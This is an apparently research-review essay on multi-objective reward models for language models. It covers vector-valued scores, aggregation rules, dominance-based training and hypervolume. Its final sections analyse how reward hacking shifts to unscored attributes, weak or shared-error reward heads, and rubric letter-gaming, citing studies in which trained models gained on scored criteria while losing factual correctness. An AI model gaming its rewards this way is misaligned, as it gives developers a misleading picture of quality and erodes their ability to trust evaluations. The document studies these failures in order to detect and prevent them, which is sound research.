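An action that scores +2 on one objective and −2 on another gets a combined value of 1.10 − 6.39 = −5.29, so the agent rejects it, although a plain sum would rate it the same as doing nothing. If the second score is −0.5 instead, the combined value is 1.10 − 0.65 = 0.45 and the agent accepts the action, whereas an agent using strict maximin would still reject it.

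They tested the rule in four small grid worlds, each with one reward for finishing the task and another for avoiding side effects. In one, the agent carries bottles that break if dropped. They compared the rule with an earlier method that first brings safety up to a threshold and only then considers performance. With the original settings, the new rule averaged 5.57 during training in the bottle task, against 2.55 for the threshold method. It stayed ahead when the researchers multiplied the performance reward by 100, but fell behind, at −4.33 against −0.21, when they multiplied the safety reward by 100. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well. The benchmark score was also a weighted sum, in which one unit of safety was worth 10 to 50 units of performance, so the experiments could not show whether such a sum is the wrong measure of success.

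Smith and colleagues suggest that these rules may reduce reward hacking. If no objective can dominate, and the measures are not too closely correlated, no single measure comes under extreme optimization pressure. They did not test this, and the effect depends on the measures failing in different ways. They also propose that the agent ask a human for help when the loss-averse rule vetoes the action a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan exists. The agent could do this only if the system kept the separate scores.

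### From ratings to a vector of scores

Developers of a vector-valued reward model first have to choose objectives and find people or models to rate responses on each one. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected such a dataset. About 1,000 annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, with two more added if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

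The final ratings differ a good deal in quality. The following table reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The weighting counts large disagreements more heavily.

| Objective | Agreement | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 |
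| Correctness | 0.79 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The simplest design puts k heads on one shared network. If $h(x,y)$ is the network's internal representation at the end of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the heads form a matrix $W$ with one column per objective. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted scores and the ratings $\mathbf{r}$:

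$$\mathcal{L} = \big\| W^{\top} h(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|^2$$

Developers can instead train each head, or a separate model for each objective, on comparisons. They ask annotators which of two responses is more correct, then which is more concise, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each set of answers. Comparisons may be easier for annotators, but they discard some information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. Some researchers train rating heads and comparison heads on the same network.

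Next, developers have to make the scores comparable. A rating of 3 is about average for correctness in NVIDIA's data, but a full standard deviation below average for coherence. If developers added the raw scores with equal weights, correctness would have about twice as much influence as coherence, because it varies twice as much. Raw scores would distort maximin even more. Complexity has the lowest mean, so it would often be the lowest score, and training would push the model towards complicated answers. Subtracting each objective's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes these differences. Developers also have to reverse any scale on which a high score is bad, which may include verbosity. Bradley–Terry scores, which are learned from comparisons, have no fixed zero point, so maximin needs an outside standard, such as a set of reference answers, to align the heads.

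NVIDIA fitted five heads to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and to its own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the smaller model was right 88.8% of the time and the larger one 92.0%, then the best published result. The researchers credit the format of the ratings, which gives a model more information than a choice between two responses and helps it distinguish length from quality.

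Their comparison suggests that the quality of the ratings mattered more. They also trained the Llama model on the original HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five objectives but only one annotator per response and text from weaker models. The model scored 66.1%, compared with 73.9% when they trained it on Anthropic's ordinary pairwise comparisons.

### Back to a single number

RewardBench requires a single score for each response, as does standard GRPO, so most vector-valued reward models need an aggregation rule. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let a small neural network choose the weights. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads trained on ratings from eight datasets. The gating network reads the prompt and assigns each objective a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It can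 give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics problem. (This is a softer mechanism than the gates described earlier.)

Most of the 19 scores were correlated with verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. The researchers corrected each score $r_i$ before adding it:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

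Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. The correction may not hold for a model that has learned to write differently from the responses in that dataset.

ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from which it was built scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3 on the same version of the test. ArmoRM's gains over the Bradley–Terry model came mainly from reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult conversations (from 65.1 to 76.8), while the score for ordinary conversations fell from 99.4 to 96.9. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having separate scores, because ArmoRM also had the verbosity correction and a gating network trained on ten sets of preference data. RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses, so it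 doesn't test how ArmoRM performs when a language model is trained to raise the score ArmoRM gives it.

ArmoRM's gating network computes its weights from the prompt alone, so the reward for every answer in a GRPO group is a weighted sum with the same weights. ArmoRM can therefore emphasise correctness in one conversation and safety in another, but it could never rank D first if its heads gave the four answers the scores above.

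### When the aggregation rule makes no difference

In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than the example suggests. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the training data by judging pairs of responses on one principle at a time. Williams then combined the scores with seven different rules, including a weighted sum, maximin, the median and the geometric mean, and used each result as the reward for PPO.

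Every version beat a baseline with one preference model, and the differences between the rules for combining the scores were no larger than noise. In conversations, crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the weighted sum to the baseline by a large margin. A second Llama 2 model did about as well as the baseline, even though its preference models were versions of GPT-2-medium, with about a twentieth as many parameters. This suggests that several narrow judgements are easier to learn than one broad one, and that most of the benefit comes from dividing the task.

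The experiment is weaker evidence that maximin is unnecessary. Williams compared the seven rules by training only GPT-2-medium, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the better response overall. Maximin is meant to prevent answers that fail badly on a single principle, and overall comparisons may not show whether a rule produces fewer of them. The method's advantage over the baseline also shrank as the models grew, and Williams warns that it may be less effective for frontier models.

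The separate models also revealed a problem with the preference data. When Williams fitted weights to a set of human choices, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was the only principle with a negative weight, which indicated that people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. Developers who noticed this could change the weight without collecting new labels. Doing so slightly reduced accuracy on the human choices, but a model that matched those choices less often might be closer to what the developers wanted.

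### Learning the scores during training

HelpSteer2, ArmoRM and MORLAIF all fit their scores before reinforcement learning begins. As the language model changes, it may start to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps learning the scores while the agent trains. Several teachers, each with a different goal, compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. It then rescores all of the agent's stored experience with the updated models, so that the agent doesn't learn from out-of-date rewards, and continues training before collecting more comparisons.

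The researchers tested LEMUR on four simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm. In most experiments, two scripted teachers had conflicting goals, such as speed and energy efficiency. LEMUR came closer to matching agents trained on the true rewards than did agents that pooled all the comparisons in one reward model or averaged the learned rewards. On one task, a method with fixed reward models improved at first and then steadily declined, as would be expected if its scores had become unreliable.

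Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers measured success. LEMUR trains several policies, each with its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and the researchers credited each teacher with the best result from any of these policies. The pooled and averaged methods had only one policy. PbMORL, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also had six policies but learned from pooled feedback. LEMUR's policies covered a clearly better range of trade-offs on one of the four tasks, and the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three. So in these experiments, none of which involved a language model, keeping each teacher's reward separate helped, but by less than the comparison with a single average suggests.

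### What each added objective costs

Scoring objectives separately takes little extra computation if they share a network. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so each extra head needs about 4,096 weights. ArmoRM's 19 heads add roughly 78,000 weights, about a thousandth of one per cent of the model. Because the researchers left the shared network unchanged, they could fit the heads on an ordinary processor and train the gating network on a single graphics card.

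Separate models take more memory and compute. LEMUR needs another reward model for every teacher. Williams avoided most of the extra memory by training small sets of weights, called adapters, on one underlying network, and these performed as well as full models. However, each adapter changes the network's calculations, so scoring a response on 12 principles takes 12 passes through the network, while 12 heads would need only one.

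Labels are usually the larger expense. At an average of 3.41 annotators per response, adding a sixth objective to HelpSteer2 would have required about 73,000 more ratings for the responses that NVIDIA kept, and perhaps twice as many with discarded work included. Each rating may add little time, since the annotator has already read the response. If the new objective is learned from comparisons instead, annotators must make separate judgements, but possibly far fewer. LEMUR normally used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, and still learned adequate policies from 260. In a small trial, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. At that rate, 3,900 would take less than ten hours, though comparing long written answers would be slower. An AI judge, as in MORLAIF, requires one more query per pair of responses, but the scores then inherit the judge's mistakes.

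A new objective is worth the expense only if its scores differ from those the developers already have. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so either rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Verbosity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in helpfulness, so scoring it separately gives developers information they can't get from the helpfulness score.

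## The case for comparing answers by dominance

Developers who keep the scores separate still have to decide how to use them. Weighted sums, gates and maximin all compare every pair of answers, even when one answer is more correct and the other is briefer. Supporters of dominance argue that when objectives conflict and nobody can justify a rate for trading one off against the other, training should not favor either answer. They would train only on pairs in which one answer dominates the other.

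### Preferences with gaps

Economists have studied preferences of this kind for decades. The completeness axiom of expected utility theory rules them out, but *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted the axiom was "appropriate or even convenient". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of the theory that doesn't need it. He thought that none of the axioms described real choices accurately, but that completeness was also hard to defend as a standard for how people should choose. In a 1964 correction, he withdrew one theorem as originally stated, but showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. A list of average scores meets that condition.

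Having no preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between answers A and B should prefer A if it improves slightly, for example by losing an unnecessary sentence. Someone who can't weigh A's correctness against B's brevity may still be unable to choose after that change.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, show how to represent such preferences. If the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of responses does, preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions:

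$$x \succeq y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)\ \text{ for all } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets a similar representation as unanimity among several complete preferences. Dominance also requires a kind of unanimity, since it prefers one answer to another only if the first scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Equivalently, every weighted sum of the scores with positive weights ranks the first answer higher.

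This lets developers limit the exchange rate between objectives without fixing it. Suppose they agree only that correctness deserves at least twice the weight of brevity and at least as much weight as harmlessness. A has a higher total than each of the other three answers under any such weights, so the developers can prefer it without choosing exact weights. Plain dominance is the extreme case, in which they allow all positive weights.

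### The money pump

The best-known objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can trade itself into a worse position. Suppose an agent that compares answers by dominance holds A, which dominates C, and has no preference between A and B or between B and C. It may swap A for B, and then B for C. It would then pay to get A back, and a trader could repeat the sequence until the agent ran out of money.

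Defenders reply that incomplete preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. An agent with cyclic preferences would see each swap as an improvement, whereas this agent has no reason to make either of the first two. It can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, so after giving up A it would refuse C. The drawback is that its choices depend on its history, since an agent that started with B could still accept C.

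The reply is convincing for a single batch of training data. If A and C are both in the batch, the algorithm compares them directly and prefers A. Over a long run, though, a model could drift from answers like A to answers like B and then to answers like C, without the first and last kinds ever appearing in the same batch. Developers can guard against this by comparing new answers with stored ones from earlier in the run.

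### From scores to preference pairs

A pipeline based on dominance would sample several answers to a prompt, score each one on every objective and compare all the pairs. The four answers form six pairs, and the only one with a dominant answer is A and C, where A dominates C. The non-dominated set is therefore A, B and D.

The pipeline could then use the decided pair as preference data. A common method for this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

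$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a score that measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. Here it would make A more likely relative to C.

With the equal-weight totals, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1.18 and A only +0.51, so it would reinforce the mostly wrong answer most strongly. Dominance ranks neither answer above the other, which removes that reinforcement but doesn't penalize B. If a model already writes answers like B three times as often as answers like A, such pairs don't directly change that ratio, and it stays roughly where earlier training left it.

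### The undecided pairs

The simplest way to handle the other five pairs is to drop them. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) does something similar with single responses. It calculates an advantage for each objective and chooses the weights that bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. If some advantages are positive and others are negative, the result is exactly zero and the response causes no update. If all the advantages are positive, the result is the smallest of them, so the method again produces a scalar, this time through a form of maximin.

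This rule can discard comparisons that dominance would keep. Suppose each advantage is the gap between an answer's score and the group average, which is 0.625 for correctness, 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.5 for brevity. A and C are above average on correctness but below it on brevity, B is the reverse, and D is slightly below average on correctness and average on the rest. All four combined advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from these answers, even though A dominates C. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers dominance pairs from responses that a similar filter removes.

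In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that refusing to sacrifice any objective stalls training at a cautious compromise, when a temporary loss on one objective might allow larger gains on the others. Their method reduces the penalty for such a loss if the weighted gains elsewhere are large enough, so it again depends on how the objectives are weighted. An AI judge gave their 8-billion-parameter model an average of 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness, against 7.03 for a method that balances the objectives' gradients. That average also weights the two scores equally, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the trades were worth making.

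Another choice is to treat undecided pairs as ties, but this can contradict the pairs that are decided. If A ties with B and B ties with C, any scalar reward must give A and C the same value, even when A is better than C. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. The first program passes the first two tests, the second passes only the third test, and the third passes only the first test. The first program is better than the third, but treating both as tied with the second would give them the same reward.

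Their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), leaves the order of undecided pairs open. It gives each response the same kind of score as DPO, uses the scores to assign a probability to every complete ranking, and raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with all the decided pairs. For the four answers, 12 of the 24 possible rankings put A above C. Their total probability is

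$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_C}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_C$ are the scores of A and C. The scores of B and D cancel out, so POLPO matches DPO when there is only one decided pair. The methods differ when pairs overlap. If two answers each dominate a third and all the scores are equal, DPO in effect treats the two comparisons as separate coin flips, with a joint probability of 1/4. But two of the six possible rankings put the third answer last, so POLPO uses 1/3.

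Yamashita and colleagues compared POLPO with DPO on the same kind of decided pairs, using short Python problems. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, POLPO solved 44.7% of the test problems and DPO solved 39.7%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, POLPO solved 67.9% and DPO solved 66.3%. On one test of following several instructions at once, POLPO scored 61.3% and DPO scored 61.0%.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence for dominance itself. The model had to fill in a small program that printed one word for multiples of one number, another for multiples of a second number, and a combined word for multiples of both. Each of 60 inputs was a separate test. With POLPO, the model reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in every run, after about 100,000 attempts. With GRPO, which rewarded the share of tests passed, it often failed to reach 90% within 512,000 attempts. In the version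 with multiples of 3 and 11, the programs written after 153,600 attempts with GRPO passed 98% of tests on average but almost never handled the input 33, which is a multiple of both.

These tasks are an easier case for dominance than the conflicting objectives that motivate it, since a correct program passes every test and no trade-off is needed. POLPO also still uses a scalar, because its ranking model gives each response a single score. But the training data don't specify an order for pairs in which neither response dominates.

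### Ranking by layers

A third treatment turns dominance into a ranking of the whole group. Non-dominated responses form the first layer. The algorithm sets them aside, finds the responses that nothing left in the group dominates, puts those in the second layer, and continues until it has placed every response. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use this method, which they call ParetoPO, to train models that call tools such as a search engine. With $N$ layers, a response in layer $\rho$ gets the advantage

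$$A_i = N - \rho + 1 + \beta\left(\frac{r_w - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} - 0.5\right)$$

where $r_w$ is the weighted sum of its scores, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest sums in its layer. If they are equal, the fraction counts as 0.5. The constant $\beta$ is at most 1, so no response can overtake one in a better layer. With equal weights and $\beta$ at 1, the four answers come out as follows:

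| Answer | Layer | Equal-weight total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

B is first again because the weighted sum settles the order within each layer. Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the sum, but each response would still be reduced to a single number, its layer number. Neither B nor D dominates C, but C would still rank below both because A happened to be in the same group.

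In the experiments, the two objectives were accuracy and economical use of tools. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO was right 80.0% of the time and made 0.9 tool calls per problem, compared with 77.8% and 2.1 calls for a model trained for accuracy alone. When Li, Qian and colleagues replaced the layers with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy fell to 77.0%, so the ranking seems to help. Accuracy stayed between 78.2% and 80.0% for most weightings of the two objectives, but fell to 71.5% when tool economy had 80% of the weight.

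Finally, developers can ask a reviewer to compare the answers. If the reviewer prefers A to B, the developers can add that pair to the training data and rule out every set of weights that puts B ahead. Each judgement shrinks the set of acceptable utilities, and enough of them would leave something close to a single scalar. This has an advantage over choosing weights at the start because the reviewer judges actual answers. It could take a lot of reviewers' time, since dominance leaves five of the six pairs here undecided, and a judgement about one prompt may not apply to another.

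### Margins for noisy scores

Learned scores contain errors, and a small error in one score can change whether one answer dominates another. If the harmlessness scorer had rated C at 0.81 instead of 0.7, A would no longer dominate it. Noise can also make one answer appear to dominate another when there is actually a trade-off between them.

In their theoretical analysis, Li, Qian and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. They add random noise to every score and ask how often one response would still be at least as good on all objectives. Response A leads response C by 0.1 on each of the three objectives. With noise of scale 0.1, A has a 73% chance of staying ahead on any single objective and a 39% chance of staying ahead on all three. C has a 2% chance of leading on all three. A pipeline could keep only the pairs above some probability, though Li, Qian and colleagues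 used this method to prove that training converges and ranked responses differently in the algorithm itself.

A fixed margin is simpler. One version ignores differences of up to 0.25, so an answer wins if it leads by more than 0.25 on some objective and trails by no more than 0.25 on any other. With this rule A beats D, because it leads by 0.3 on correctness and trails by only 0.2 on brevity. D also beats C, but A no longer does, since none of its leads over C exceeds 0.25. Worse, answers that score (0.4, 0.2, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, 0.4) form a cycle, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. An agent with these preferences would have a positive reason to make every trade in a money pump. POLPO couldn't use such comparisons either, because no complete ranking agrees with a cycle.

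A stricter rule avoids cycles by requiring the winner to be at least as good on every objective and ahead by more than the margin on at least one. This prevents a trivial lead from counting as an improvement, but it doesn't protect against the noise that would stop A from dominating C. The rule also decides fewer pairs than plain dominance. A still beats C with a margin of 0.05, but the rule decides none of the six pairs with a margin of 0.25.

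### Writing an answer that beats both

When two answers conflict, developers can look for a third that is better than both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, do this for datasets in which annotators compared the same two responses on several objectives. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, the conflict rate was 12% with three objectives and 18% with five. When the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on subsets with different conflict rates, more conflict led to worse results on both objectives. But training on fewer conflicting pairs also narrowed the range of trade-offs that the models could offer.

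Their method first trains a separate model for each objective. It combines these models in different proportions to write new answers, then has the models review and rewrite them. It keeps a new answer only if it scores higher than both original answers on every objective. For answers A and D, a new answer scoring (0.95, 0.85, 0.6) would qualify. DPO then trains the models to prefer the new answer to each of the originals, so the objectives don't conflict in any training pair.

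The result depends on the scores used to select the drafts, and the models being trained produce those scores. When Li, Zhang and colleagues checked the selected BeaverTails responses with outside reward models, harmlessness had improved but helpfulness had fallen by 0.4 on average. Many of the new responses therefore probably did not dominate the old ones on the outside models' scores. The final models still offered better trade-offs than the baselines.

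This method still uses scalars at several points. If several drafts qualify, it picks the one with the highest average reward. The proportions used to write the drafts are weights, as are the proportions used to combine the finished models when a user asks a question. The method also doesn't help when the objectives really conflict and no better answer exists.

### Hypervolume

Developers can also postpone the choice by training several policies with different trade-offs. They then need a measure of how good the whole set is. Hypervolume is the size of the region of possible scores that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed corner. With two objectives it is an area. Suppose one policy always writes A and another always writes B, and only correctness and brevity count. Each covers a rectangle from the corner at zero to its own scores, and the overlap counts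 once:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 1.0 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.41$$

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train a set of policies, five by default, to maximize hypervolume. The policies share one network but have separate output heads. Multiplying each policy's scores rewards it for doing well on the objectives, and subtracting the overlap between policies rewards the set for variety. Nobody has to choose weights for the objectives, and doubling the scale of one objective would double every hypervolume without changing which set is best.

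The single number now describes a set of policies instead of a response, but it still involves a trade-off between objectives. If the developers could keep only two of the policies that write A, B and D, they would keep A and B, whose area of 0.41 is slightly larger than the 0.40 for B and D or the 0.39 for A and D. B is mostly wrong, but it is in the best pair because it is so brief. If the corner were moved to 0.5 on correctness, B would have no area, and A and D would become the best pair, with 0.14 against 0.12 for A and B. Mukherjee and colleagues rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 and fix the corner at zero.

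ParetoPO also uses hypervolume, in an earlier stage of training. It multiplies the weighted sum of a response's scores by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when recent results have enlarged the hypervolume. This encourages the model to explore new trade-offs, but each response still receives one number. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid weights during training by leaving the choice among the finished policies to developers, who must then decide how much correctness to give up for brevity.

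## The case that more outputs only move the exploit

The hypervolume of such a set depends only on the objectives that somebody chose to score. If those are correctness and brevity, a policy that hides its uncertainty counts the same as one that admits it. Sceptics about reward vectors expect the exploit to move there. In their view, a longer list of scores changes which attribute of an answer suffers, but not how much the developers lose. (An attribute here is anything people value in an outcome, whether or not anybody scores it.)

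### The attributes nobody scores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise this worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values L attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The person always prefers more of every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. The attributes compete for resources because the robot can reach only states $s$ that satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute i also has a minimum, $b_i$. The robot raises the proxy step by step to its highest feasible value or, if there is none, without limit.

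If this process settles at a state $s^*$, every unscored attribute ends at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unscored attribute } k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the process settled with an unscored attribute above its minimum, the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored one. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

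Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, and their main theorem identifies when it is. The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Only under this condition is it guaranteed that, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the person ends up below that level if the minimum of some unscored attribute is low enough.

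Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The person values the sum of all four attributes, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 on each scored attribute and 6 on each unscored one, for a total of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. Shifting resources to the scored attributes can raise the total to 20, when all four are at 5. Further optimisation lowers it to 14.1, with about 7.1 on each scored attribute and nothing on the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their own simulation, where the person ends up worse off whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

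The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records reviewers' doubts about how well the results apply to real systems. For language models, the least realistic assumption is complete optimisation. Training runs end after a limited number of steps, and most include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the theorem describes where training pressure leads without predicting how far a particular run will go.

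### A budget of twelve units

A smaller invented example applies the argument to reward vectors. Suppose training can divide 12 units of effort among an answer's completeness, clarity, accuracy and candour about uncertainty. Effort stands for anything in limited supply, such as space in the answer or training updates. An attribute that receives $e$ units has quality $\sqrt{e}$. The developers value the sum of the four qualities but score only completeness and clarity.

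Any policy that puts effort into accuracy or candour could move that effort to completeness, which would raise one score and leave the other unchanged. This would increase any function that rises with both scores, such as a weighted sum or a product. A policy that maximises such a function therefore puts no effort into accuracy or candour.

The same exchange shows that the original policy is dominated. The non-dominated policies are exactly those that spend all 12 units on completeness and clarity, in any proportion. Developers who compare policies by dominance can choose any such split, from 6 units on each to 12 on one, but every option leaves nothing for the other two attributes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that Pareto optimality on the scored objectives is not sufficient in multi-objective reinforcement learning if policies are judged by an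 unknown true reward.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) proves a related result for agents that divide a budget of effort. If no weighted sum of the scores leads to a given division, neither does any other rule under which a higher score never hurts. (Answer D, which maximin chose and no weighted sum could, is no counterexample, because there the developers were choosing among four fixed answers.)

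With equal weights, adding scores has the following effect:

| Scored attributes | Completeness | Clarity | Accuracy | Candour | Value to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, clarity | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Completeness, clarity, accuracy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.00 |
| All four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.93 |

Adding the third score protects accuracy but leaves candour at zero. It also raises the total value from 4.90 to 6.00, so the sceptics need a further premise to conclude that nothing has improved. They could argue that a complete lack of candour does great harm. If it took 10 points off the total, the result would be −5.1 with two scores and −4.0 with three, and neither model would be fit for release.

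The budget example also assumes that a model does nothing it isn't scored on. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax this assumption. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the model behaves as if it gave attribute i the weight

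$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the attribute has a score} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is its value to the developers, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward drives behaviour. Unscored attributes now usually receive too little effort instead of none.

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and all the other weights are 1, scoring completeness and clarity gives them 4.8 units each and leaves 1.2 each for accuracy and candour. Adding a score for accuracy gives each scored attribute 3.7 units and reduces candour to 0.9. Candour, the only attribute still unscored, is therefore neglected more than before, even though the model's overall value to the developers rises from 6.57 to 6.73.

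Wang and Huang compare the usual practice of fixing one hack after another to whack-a-mole. They expect this to get harder when models use tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the share of attributes that are scored falls unless spending on evaluation keeps pace. Less extra evaluation may be needed than this suggests, since one test of the finished work can catch errors from many interactions.

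### Exploits on the scored objectives

A score can also fail to protect its own objective, because training may raise the score of whichever head is easiest to fool. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), on image generation, tests reward models on human choices and hypothesises that the less accurate ones are more prone to exploitation. Adding heads also makes a weak one more likely. If each of 19 heads had an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 62%.

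Dominance is only a partial defence. If a faulty brevity head gives a useless answer a score of 1.0, answer A can't dominate it, just as A couldn't dominate B.

An error that all the heads share is worse for dominance. If a confident tone adds 0.2 to every score, an answer that deserves (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) receives (0.8, 0.8, 0.6). It then dominates a plainly worded answer that deserves and receives (0.7, 0.7, 0.5). Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. They study several judges of the same quality $q$, where judge j gives the score $r_j$ with error $e_j$. For any amount $h$, which may vary between answers,

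$$r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

The scores could therefore equally reflect better answers or harsher judges, and the judges' disagreement does not change. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports hacks that survive in groups of reward models for this reason.

Finally, a model can satisfy each objective as written without satisfying its intent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. A verifier model checked each answer against that question's rubric of weighted criteria. Three frontier models from different companies then compared answers from before and after training. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges not using them preferred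 the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. A long answer could therefore mention everything in its rubric and still be misleading. The result shows that a detailed rubric isn't enough, though the researchers ran each configuration only once. They trained on a weighted sum of the criteria, so the result doesn't show that a method using the separate scores would do as badly.

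### What would show that an exploit has moved

Each route leaves a different pattern when developers compare the training scores with an independent measurement:

| Route | Training scores | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored attribute | Scores rise | Confirms the gains, but an attribute without a score gets worse |
| Weakest head | One score rises sharply | Shows little or no gain on that objective |
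| Shared error | All scores rise | Shows little or no gain on any objective |
| Letter of the objective | Scores rise | Confirms that answers meet the written criteria, but judges without the criteria rate them no better or worse |

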